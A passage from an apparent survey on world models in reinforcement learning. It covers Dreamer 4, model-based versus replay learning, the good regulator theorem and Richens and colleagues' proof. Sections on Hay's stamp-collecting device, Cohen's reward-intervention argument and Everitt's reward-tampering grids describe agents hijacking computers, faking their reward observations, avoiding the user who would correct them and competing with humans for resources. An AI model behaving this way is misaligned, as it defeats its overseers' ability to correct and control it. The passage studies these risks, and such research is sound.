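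| VPT with live practice | 2,500 | 270,000 | 194,000 | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | none | none | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in about seven of every 1,000 hour-long episodes. It did much better at earlier stages, making a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision and language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practising inside the learned model also produced better results than imitation alone, with larger gains at the harder stages.

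Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's model separately by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill the scene with structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. Murphy adds that it runs more slowly than earlier Dreamer models but is accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in real experience.

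The model could also predict the effects of actions in worlds where it had seen only video. The researchers gave it videos of all three of the game's worlds but the mouse and keyboard inputs for only one. In the other two, which look very different, its predictions achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that full action data would have brought, depending on the measure of image quality.

### When the model is wrong

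Small errors add up over a rollout. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that a whole 15-step rollout is right is $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%, and for 50 steps it is about 36%. In practice the errors aren't independent, because after one wrong prediction the model has to continue from a state that may be impossible in the real environment and so absent from its training data. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, note that predicted states typically become less realistic the longer a learned model runs.

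DreamerV3 limits the build-up of model errors by starting every imagined rollout from a moment in real experience and keeping it short. But the critic then has to estimate all the rewards after the last step, and it learns largely from imagined rollouts, so model errors can still affect its estimates. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames as it generates new ones, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

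Even a rare model error can do harm if the policy learns to exploit it. Training favours actions that score well in the model, whether they are good or the model overrates them. Suppose one line of the ring's transition table wrongly lists the goal as the result of moving from C towards D. In this model, the route through C reaches the goal in two moves and is worth 0.9 from the start, so the policy will prefer it to the route through A, which is worth 0.81. In the real maze, the agent arrives in D instead and needs two more moves, so it earns only 0.729.

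DreamerV3 alternates between collecting experience in the real environment and practising in its model, so it soon corrects the model's errors. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings and has no such check, so it uses other safeguards. Training penalises the policy for departing too far from the imitation policy, which keeps it near behaviour that the recordings cover. The predictor trains on ordinary stretches of play, because a selection rich in successes would make it too optimistic. It also does not receive the current task as an input, so that it does not predict a diamond merely because the agent has been told to get one.

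### Could stored experience do the same job?

Van Hasselt and colleagues doubted that a learned model was useful for this kind of practice. Many model-free agents already learn repeatedly from stored past transitions, a technique called experience replay. If a model matched those transitions perfectly and the agent used it only to reproduce them, the updates would be the same as in replay. An imperfect model used the same way should do no better, and it takes more computation than replay.

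They tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, a system whose policy learned entirely from a model's simulated play. Their own agent was a version of Rainbow DQN, a model-free system with replay, changed mainly to start learning sooner and look further ahead in the rewards it had recorded. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, compared with about 102,000 for SimPLe, and by 100,000 its score was roughly 25% higher. It also used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones.

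A related proof covers simple linear value estimates. Learning from uniformly replayed episodes is stable, but if a model's predictions replace the recorded outcomes, the estimates can grow without limit. The model may predict states that the agent never practises from, so nothing directly corrects the values of those states.

DreamerV3 later outperformed Rainbow on Atari, which weakens the experimental part of this case, though it did so with far more play than in the 2019 comparison. But complete systems differ in so many ways that one system's win doesn't show that its model was responsible. The argument about replay is also limited, because stored transitions don't show what would happen if the agent took an action it has never tried. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought models were more promising for searching ahead from the current state. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't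 exist, the agent looks for it and collects data to correct the mistake.

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined why generalising with a model should work better than generalising with a value network, since both can generalise to new situations. Their answer begins with a theorem about an agent that knows which environments are possible and has seen some transitions. The agent can discard every environment that contradicts the data and keep the value functions that are optimal in the rest. Or it can keep every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, without ruling out environments first. The first method never leaves more candidates than the second, and sometimes leaves fewer.

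For example, suppose an agent could be in either of two mazes. In one, pulling a lever lights a red lamp and the reward is behind the left door. In the other, the lever lights a blue lamp and the reward is behind the right door. The agent pulls the lever and sees red. An agent that reasons about models now knows to go left. The Bellman equation, however, compares only the value of pulling the lever with the value of the situation that follows, and those are the same in both mazes. Both sets of values satisfy the equation, so an agent that relies on it alone cannot use the lamp's colour to work out which maze it is in.

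The theorem also shows that the advantage disappears if any action could lead to any state, because observing one transition then provides no information about the others. An agent benefits from a model only if the environment has regularities that the model can learn.

Young and colleagues showed the same effect with neural networks in mazes of 3 by 3 squares. All their agents trained on every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from test mazes with two walls. They counted an agent as successful if, in most of its 30 training runs, it learned to choose the right move in every square.

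| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest square | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In one test maze, the agent had to move right from the bottom middle square. Moving up from there had been better in every one-wall maze, and the replay agent had no data from the test maze to show that up no longer worked. The model's task was easier because it only had to learn that a move succeeds unless a wall is in the way. It could apply that rule to moves missing from the data, and with longer rollouts it could find the whole path from a single square.

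The researchers then tested larger tasks, giving every agent the same number of real or imagined transitions per update. A simple learned model beat replay in the more complex random mazes and in a grid where the agent had to switch on every button. It did worse than replay in an open grid that gave each position an unrelated code, and the gap widened as the grid grew. The researchers designed these tasks to favour models, with simple regularities and occasional free visits to rewarding states, so the results show when a model can help but not how often it will.

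In one task, the agent had to activate the ends of several pipes at the same moment, and got no reward for activating only some of them. On some of the harder versions, agents that practised in a learned model did better than agents that practised in a perfect simulator. The learned model wrongly predicted a partial reward when most of the pipe ends were active, which let the agents improve step by step. Moderately trained models helped more than fully trained ones, so the agents were benefiting from the model's mistakes.

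### Model-free agents that learn to predict

A learned model may also be useful just because training it gives the network good internal features. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with an algorithm called MR.Q. It turns states and actions into lists of numbers known as embeddings:

$$z_s = f(s), \qquad z_{sa} = g(z_s, a), \qquad (\tilde{z}_{s'}, \tilde{r}, \tilde{d}) = z_{sa}^{\top} m$$

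The last expression uses a single linear map $m$ to predict the next state's embedding, the reward and whether the episode ends. During training, MR.Q predicts several steps ahead using the actions the agent took, and compares these predictions with what happened. The value network and the policy then learn from the embeddings by ordinary model-free methods. MR.Q never uses its predictions to search or to generate imagined experience.

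The researchers expected this to work because of a result about linear value estimates. If an agent computes values as a weighted sum of features, learning those values directly gives the same answer as calculating them from a linear model of the same features. The better the features predict rewards and what comes next, the lower the limit on the error in that answer. Training the features to predict should therefore make values easier to learn. MR.Q departs from the theory in some respects; for example, its value network is not linear.

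MR.Q was tested on 118 environments with the same settings. It had the best average scores on two sets of simulated robot tasks and came slightly behind a specialised algorithm on a third. DreamerV3, with 40 times as many parameters, beat it on Atari. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed MR.Q's predictive losses and trained the whole network on values alone, performance fell on all four benchmarks. The drop on Atari was 0.78 on a scale normalised to human scores, while the drop on robot control from images was only 7% of the maximum score.

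"Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning", which introduced MR.Q, suggests that better features may be the main benefit of model-based methods, even in systems that plan. Its evidence is limited to standard benchmarks, and it acknowledges that harder tasks may be needed before search reliably helps. MR.Q is also not equipped for partial observability or for tasks where rewards are very hard to find.

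Fujimoto and colleagues call MR.Q model-free but say it blurs the boundary with model-based methods. It chooses actions like a model-free agent, but its designers also trained one component to predict what those actions will do. Finding a predictor inside MR.Q would therefore not be evidence that reward alone produces one. Testing that requires agents trained with no prediction loss.

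## The stamp-collecting device: a thought experiment about an agent that plans

MuZero and Dreamer plan or practise inside models of a board game, a video game or a simulated robot, so their plans can't reach beyond those settings. Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a planner whose model covers the whole world. In his short piece *The Stamp Collecting Device*, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, a stamp collector builds a machine that runs for one year with an internet connection. It can only send and receive packets, the small bundles of data that make up internet traffic.

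The machine contains a model of the universe. The model gives the probability of each state of the world, predicts which packets will arrive, and simulates the effects of any packets the machine might send. For every possible sequence of packets, the machine predicts the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. It then sends the sequence with the highest count.

A sequence that bids in online auctions would bring in some stamps. One that takes over computers across the internet to get stamps might bring in far more. Nothing in the machine's design favours the auctions, and the story ends with a world full of stamps. Hay expects readers to object that the machine would surely realise the collector didn't mean this, or would stop at 170,000 stamps. He answers that the whole design is known and has no step that would make it do either: "It simply selects the output maximizing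 the number of stamps."

The machine picks the plan to infect computers by using its model to predict the result. It doesn't learn from reward. It has never infected a computer, and nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Hay's collector programmed the goal, the number of stamps, directly into the machine. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to infer what produces reward from the rewards it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent can never be certain of the answer from its observations. In The Conversation, they illustrate this using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number in the camera's picture.

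The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward arrives through the camera. A planner that maximises reward will then try to control what the camera sees.

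A rational agent would run the test even if it thought the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose it has 100 days left, and its ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6. Holding up a sheet with a 1 on it takes a full day, during which the agent does no work and the box drops to 0. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can keep the sheet there and collect 100 in total, compared with 60 for working. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent goes back to work after one day and collects 59.4. The test is worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than $0.6/40.6$, or about 1.5%. With only one day left, the probability has to be above 60%.

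With the same numbers, a pessimistic agent would avoid the test. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. The worst predicted result is 59.4 for testing and 60 for working, so the agent keeps working.

The 2022 argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and says where each might fail.

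| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | An agent that never asks where reward comes from, which Cohen thinks unlikely |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | A pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
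| It can test the hypotheses, at a cost that is small according to both | An agent that plans only a short way ahead |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A sealed room that holds the agent and its operator until the episode ends |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win | No case that Cohen finds likely |

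The first four assumptions lead to the test with the paper. The last two imply that people couldn't keep such an agent away from its reward. The agent could always make a high reading slightly more certain by guarding the camera better, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to compete with people for energy and win. Cohen estimates a 10% chance that, if developers build dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem, at least one assumption fails for every such agent. He calls his figures optimistic, but they are personal judgements. The third and fourth assumptions also depend heavily on how developers train an agent and where they use it.

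### Rewards that the agent has never received

Both stories fit a model-based agent better than a model-free one. Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step, and a particular sequence of ten actions leads to a large reward that its designers didn't intend. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences. An agent that acts at random will find the right one about once in 1,048,576 tries, and has a 37% chance of not finding it in that many tries. Until it does, a model-free learner gets no reward from the sequence, so it has nothing to reinforce. When it first succeeds, one-step Q-learning raises only the score for the tenth action, just as the Q-learner in the ring of rooms corrected one entry at a time.

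Ordinary training can make the discovery even less likely. Suppose the agent has learned to choose one action 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. If all ten steps require one of the rarer actions, its chance of completing the sequence is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. If each correct step brought a small reward, the agent could instead find the steps one at a time, in about four tries each and forty altogether.

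A planner with an accurate model can simulate the sequences. If it reuses the work for sequences that begin the same way, checking all of them takes 1,398,100 simulated moves and no real ones. It can then carry out the right sequence on its first attempt. The model must also predict the reward at the end, which the agent has never received. Hay's machine can do this because its designer gave it a rule for counting stamps. An agent that learns to predict reward from experience has to generalise correctly from the rewards it has seen, and it may fail to predict the reward in a situation unlike any it has encountered.

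Hay's machine is much more powerful than any real planner. Its model is never wrong, whereas MuZero's predictions were worst for sequences of actions that the agent seldom chose, and a strange plan that collects many stamps would be one of those. The machine also checks every possible sequence. A real planner can't, because even a single packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum size, can have $2^{12{,}000}$ different contents, a number with more than 3,600 digits. It must use rules of thumb, such as MuZero's prior, which would probably steer it away from most strange plans. Finally, the machine's objective stays fixed for the whole year, while a learning agent's estimate of what is valuable changes with experience, and its designers may change the reward.

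### Two planners with the same model

Even a perfect model doesn't determine what a planner will aim for. Hay's machine has a badly chosen objective, but it fills the world with real stamps and doesn't interfere with the count. The agent with the camera corrupts the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls this second kind of failure "wireheading", a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

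Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared planners that differ only in how they score the future. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent choosing at time $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and a "current-reward-function" agent maximises the second:

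$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive, including the effects of any change to the reward function. The other agent scores every future state with its current reward function.

In the example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function's settings start out reversed, giving 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the settings directly. With two rocks and one diamond on the grid, each plan gives the following reward per step once it is complete.

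| Plan | Reward received | Score by the present reward function | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and push in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user and push in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Switch the diamond setting and push in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The standard agent chooses the third plan and tampers. The current-reward-function agent predicts the same three futures but chooses the first plan, because a diamond in the goal area lowers its reward under the present settings. It leaves the settings alone, but it does the opposite of what the designers wanted and avoids the person who could correct it.

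Everitt and colleagues can remove the agent's reason to avoid the user by changing how it predicts its own behaviour. The agent in the table foresees that a correction would make it push diamonds later. A different version plans as if its present reward function will govern all its future choices. Passing the user makes no difference to that agent's plan, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the settings. Once the user has corrected it, it evaluates its plans with the new settings and pushes in the diamond. The result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

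Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference using an agent with a box inside it that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get a high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan, the plan to hack the box will probably get a low score.

Small simulations illustrate both objectives. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of demonstrations of idealised reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid with a square that lets the agent replace every later reward with about $10^{16}$, more than any amount of ordinary play could earn. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post from DeepMind, a standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid soon learned to tamper, and a current-reward-function agent didn't. The standard agent collected more reward, but the other agent did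 much better at collecting diamonds.

The DeepMind experiment compares two objectives, not planning with model-free learning. The current-reward-function agent was itself model-free. It learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and followed whichever one matched the current settings. So an agent can judge by its current reward function without a model. Tampering didn't require foresight either, because the switches were only a few squares away and the standard agent could find them while exploring. If reaching the switches had taken an exact sequence of ten steps, a planner would have had the advantage described above.

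### Scoring the model instead of the picture

Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't solve the problem of the magic box. In that problem, the agent puts something false in the picture and never touches the rule that turns the picture into a reward. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If its reward function counts the diamonds in the picture, four fakes bring a reward of 4 and one real diamond brings 1. A planner that scores the future with its present reward function would still choose the fakes.

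Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can remove the fakes later, so a model has to track the real diamonds' positions to predict the agent's observations well. A reward function based on those positions gives no reward for fakes. Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a drug addict. He can predict that addiction would change his values, but he judges that future by his current values, which include his health and his family.

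The proposal makes the agent depend on its model in a new way, because the model is now what gets scored. Hibbard accepts that the model must be accurate, and points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that an agent has no direct access to its environment, so its model is the best thing available to score. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the model correctly. If it misinterprets some of the model's internal states, the agent could score well by getting into those states.

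Cohen thinks this can't work in general, because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. Without one, he expects a current-reward-function agent to build other agents that feed it whatever observations score highest. He worries much less about planners changing their reward function, because an agent that is given the function doesn't need to model it as part of the world, and so can't plan to change it. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about learned models, since an agent with no reason to interfere with its model would keep a stable relation between the world and the model's internal states. The practical difficulty for designers is working out which of those states represent diamonds, and in a large network, probes address this kind of problem.

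### Is reward what a trained agent aims for?

The planners so far had objectives that someone wrote down. Many trained agents have none. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse the signal that shapes an agent with the agent's goal. His argument is easiest to see in a policy-gradient method, a model-free method that adjusts the policy directly. In its simplest form, the method changes the network's weights $\theta$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ as follows:

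$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward that followed the action, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The reward scales the change in the weights, but the policy network doesn't need to receive $G$ as an input or represent it internally.

Consider a robot that gets a reward each time it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens the network activity that led to the reward, such as recognising litter and turning towards the bin. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the reward button unless those thoughts helped produce a rewarded action. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has made pressing it more likely. On Turner's account, the robot may end up with a goal related to litter, or a collection of habits, and it could understand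 how the button works without being drawn to press it.

Turner later said he should have stated at the start that the essay analyses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, though he didn't mean that its lesson applies only to these methods. He accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for high reward, as in an idealised planner that scores every future, but not that this describes AlphaZero as a whole.

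His critics say that AlphaZero optimises for winning, whichever method its designers used to train the networks. A fixed rule in its simulator scores each finished game as a win or a loss, and AlphaZero would still search for wins under that rule if, for example, someone tuned it by an evolutionary process.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reward", which can mean a win on the board or the number that the training program records. AlphaZero does search for wins, although most lines in its search stop at an estimate from the value network, well before the end of the game. It cannot plan to change the recorded number, however far ahead it searches, because its simulator contains only positions and moves. A planner could form such a plan if its model included the computer and the people around it.

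Cohen's essay challenges the claim more broadly. He concedes that a chess agent could earn superhuman amounts of reward by trying only to win. But many tasks require an agent to learn as it goes what brings reward. Suppose it faces one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, he argues, it must use its first rewards as evidence about how the game gives reward, and then act to get more. His opponents answered that people begin a new game with expectations about what counts as success and adjust them as they play. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, learning what causes success and then pursuing it is the same as optimising reward.

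Cohen's example is a good reason to expect capable agents to pay attention to reward, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a false score to a real win. An agent could use the score as evidence of how to win without making the score its goal. Whether it keeps the score separate from its goal is the same question as whether reward tracks the box or the camera. Cohen expects an agent that learns to optimise reward in new games to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

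Model-based agents can also learn to value things other than reward. In Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the agent plans with a learned model and a learned value function, and can't evaluate the true reward function in situations it hasn't experienced. Byrnes argues that such an agent has goals but generally doesn't aim at the reward signal. Learning attaches value to concepts in its model that predict reward, and the reward signal is just one of them. He distinguishes a strong drive to wirehead, in which the agent values only the signal, from a weak drive, in which it values the signal along with other things. He thinks the weak drive is more likely.

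The order in which the agent learns its concepts matters. A simple rule gives each concept $i$ a weight $w_i$, and corrects the weights of all the concepts present when a reward $r$ arrives:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\Big(r - \sum_j w_j\Big)$$

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of litter it bins, and the concept "litter in the bin" has already reached a weight of 1. The robot then learns that a signal in its circuits rises whenever litter goes in the bin. The prediction is already perfect, so the term in brackets is 0 and the concept of the signal gains no weight. A plan to raise the signal without touching any litter is therefore worth nothing. If the robot had learned both concepts together from the start, each would have a weight of 0.5, and the same plan would be worth half as much as binning litter.

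The protection is fragile, because the robot might raise the signal by accident. It would then receive a reward of 1 after predicting 0, and the signal would begin to gain weight. Byrnes lists other influences. For instance, learning may give most of the credit to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, which makes the reward signal itself a poor candidate for that credit. He considers it an open question whether such an agent would grab its own reward button.

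### Would selection produce planners anyway?

If planners can foresee rewards that other agents can only find by chance, training might produce planners even when the algorithm contains no model. *Convergence Towards World-Models* gives an informal argument for part of this claim. A system under selection, whether a neural network in training or an evolving species, starts with no information about what its score depends on. It gets some information from each score about how its actions affect the environment. If an action changes the scored quantity directly, a simple response may be enough. If the effect passes through several intermediate steps, the best action also depends on everything else that influences those steps. The more steps there are between action and score, the more of the environment a successful system has to take into account.

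The essay allows that such a system might not plan, and might instead model its surroundings in detail and then look up a fixed response. It also predicts that rules for controlling a good substitute for the score will develop first, and may become too well established for better rules to replace them. Selection could then produce a planner that pursues the substitute.

Planners have an advantage because they can avoid losses that other agents can't. Suppose a stamp-buying agent gets 10 stamps a week from the right dealer and none from any other. Every 20 weeks the right dealer changes, and a public notice names the new one in advance. An agent that relies on habit needs five weeks of failed orders before it switches, so it averages 7.5 stamps a week. A planner that understands the notice switches on time and averages 10. If someone repeatedly copies the more successful agents and discards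 the rest, the planners should take over.

This argument holds only if the planner's model is accurate enough and planning is worth its cost. Let the planner read each notice correctly with probability $q$, lose ten weeks of stamps whenever it is wrong, and spend the equivalent of $c$ stamps a week on computation. Its weekly average is then

$$10 - 5(1-q) - c$$

If $c$ is 1, the planner beats the habit-based agent only when $q$ is above 0.7. If the dealer changes every 200 weeks instead of every 20, the habit-based agent averages 9.75 stamps a week, and even a planner that never makes a mistake averages only 9.

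Searching through more plans can make an inaccurate model more harmful. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its forecasts for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest forecast will look about 3.2 better than it is. Supporters of the selection argument answer that model-free agents also misjudge situations and can be easier to exploit. They add that the strongest Go programs combine learned networks with search.

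Go suits planners unusually well, since its rules never change and a program can simulate any line of play. In most of the other tasks that Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero, search after training did little to improve performance. Selection for high scores could therefore favour planners in one environment and agents that act from habit in another. Richens and colleagues avoid this comparison by starting with an agent that already succeeds at a wide range of goals and asking what can be inferred about its environment from its choices.

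## The proof that an agent good at many goals contains a model

Long before Richens and colleagues, two cybernetics researchers tried to argue from success to a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Conant and Ashby hoped this would give neuroscience a theoretical basis, because it implied that a brain good at keeping its owner alive must model its surroundings. Their theorem shows much less than that, and a later proof had to close its gaps.

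### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system is in a state $s$, the regulator responds with an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is good if its outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Suppose a heating system keeps a room at 20°C on 70% of days and at 25°C on the other 30%. The entropy of the temperature is 0.88 bits. If the share of 20°C days rises to 80%, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that produces different outcomes from the same state can't be optimal. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant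 and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has one fixed action for each state of the system, and this mapping from states to actions is what they mean by a model.

Such a mapping is just a policy and doesn't have to predict anything. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that only copied the state to its output would qualify too. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, also objects to citing the theorem as proof that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model is so loose that it covers systems that don't use one.

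A result can also have low entropy and still be bad. In the discussion under *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tried to clean them would succeed on some days and fail on others. One that did nothing would get the same filthy streets every day, and the theorem would count it as the better regulator. Wentworth replied that any problem of maximising expected utility can be rewritten as one of minimising entropy, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't work for the rewritten version.

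One response is to accept that the model may be trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay forever within limits that an observer considers good, such as a room temperature between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that the observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. The result covers robots and organisms that seem to have no model, because an agent with only one internal state can have one unchanging belief. But the observer attributes these beliefs, and a different observer could attribute different ones.

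### Why an agent might have to store a model

Wentworth instead changes the problem so that the regulator has to remember something. It first receives information $X$ about the system and stores a summary, $M$. Later it receives information $Y$, which determines the task, and must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Storage uses resources, so $M$ should be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

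Suppose an agent watches ten tosses of a coin that may be biased, and will later bet on the eleventh. If it knows the bet will be at even odds, it only has to remember which side came up more often. If the odds could be anything, it has to remember the number of heads, because each count from 0 to 10 implies a different probability for the next toss, and for any two probabilities the best bets differ at some odds. The agent can still forget the order of the tosses, so its summary needs only 11 possible values, although there are 1,024 possible sequences.

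Wentworth proves the general version. The summary must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the first information, $P(S|X)$, if four conditions hold:

- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
- It receives some information before it knows the task, and has to store it.
- It stores as little as it can.
- The tasks vary enough that any difference in those probabilities would change the best decision in at least one task.

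This is a much more convincing model than Conant and Ashby's mapping, although it may be only a state representation. (Experiments have also addressed what an agent's memory must encode.) The last condition matters most for what follows, because an agent that has to be ready for many tasks can't ignore most of what it could know, as an agent with one task can.

### What Richens and colleagues prove

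Richens and colleagues also rely on variety, but they don't require perfect decisions or minimal storage, and they recover a predictor of what actions do. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent is goal-conditioned, which means it chooses actions based on a goal it is given, and it doesn't choose at random.

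The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives joined by "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by carrying out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

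The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent would achieve 80% of the time. This is a regret bound, and it has to hold for every goal up to depth $n$. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

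$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound gives these values:

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.005 |

Greater depth can compensate for low competence. Even if an agent achieves thousand-step goals only a tenth as often as it could, its behavior reveals a fairly accurate model. The bound is less informative for rare events. At depth 51, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.01 could be zero, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. If an event is certain or impossible, the estimate is exact.

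### How the agent's choices reveal a probability

The proof consists of a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$. Call that result a success. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, each of which involves returning to $s$ and taking action $a$ a total of $m$ times:

- Take action $a$ at the very start, and then get at most $k$ successes in the $m$ tries.
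- Take some other action $b$ at the very start, and then get more than $k$ successes in the $m$ tries.

The first action only shows which alternative the agent is aiming for. Each try then adds two steps, one to reach $s$ and take the action and one to see the result, so $m$ tries need a depth of $2m+1$. A depth of 51 allows 25 tries.

There is no time limit, and the agent can always return to $s$, so it can complete all its tries. It can't influence how many succeed, because it must take the same action in the same state each time. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The agent's only important decision is therefore its opening bet.

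In this example, an action succeeds with probability 0.7 and an agent tries it ten times. The table gives the chances for values of $k$ near the middle, and compares the best possible agent with one whose failure rate is 0.5.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best agent chooses | Agent with failure rate 0.5 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
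| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 | at most 8 |

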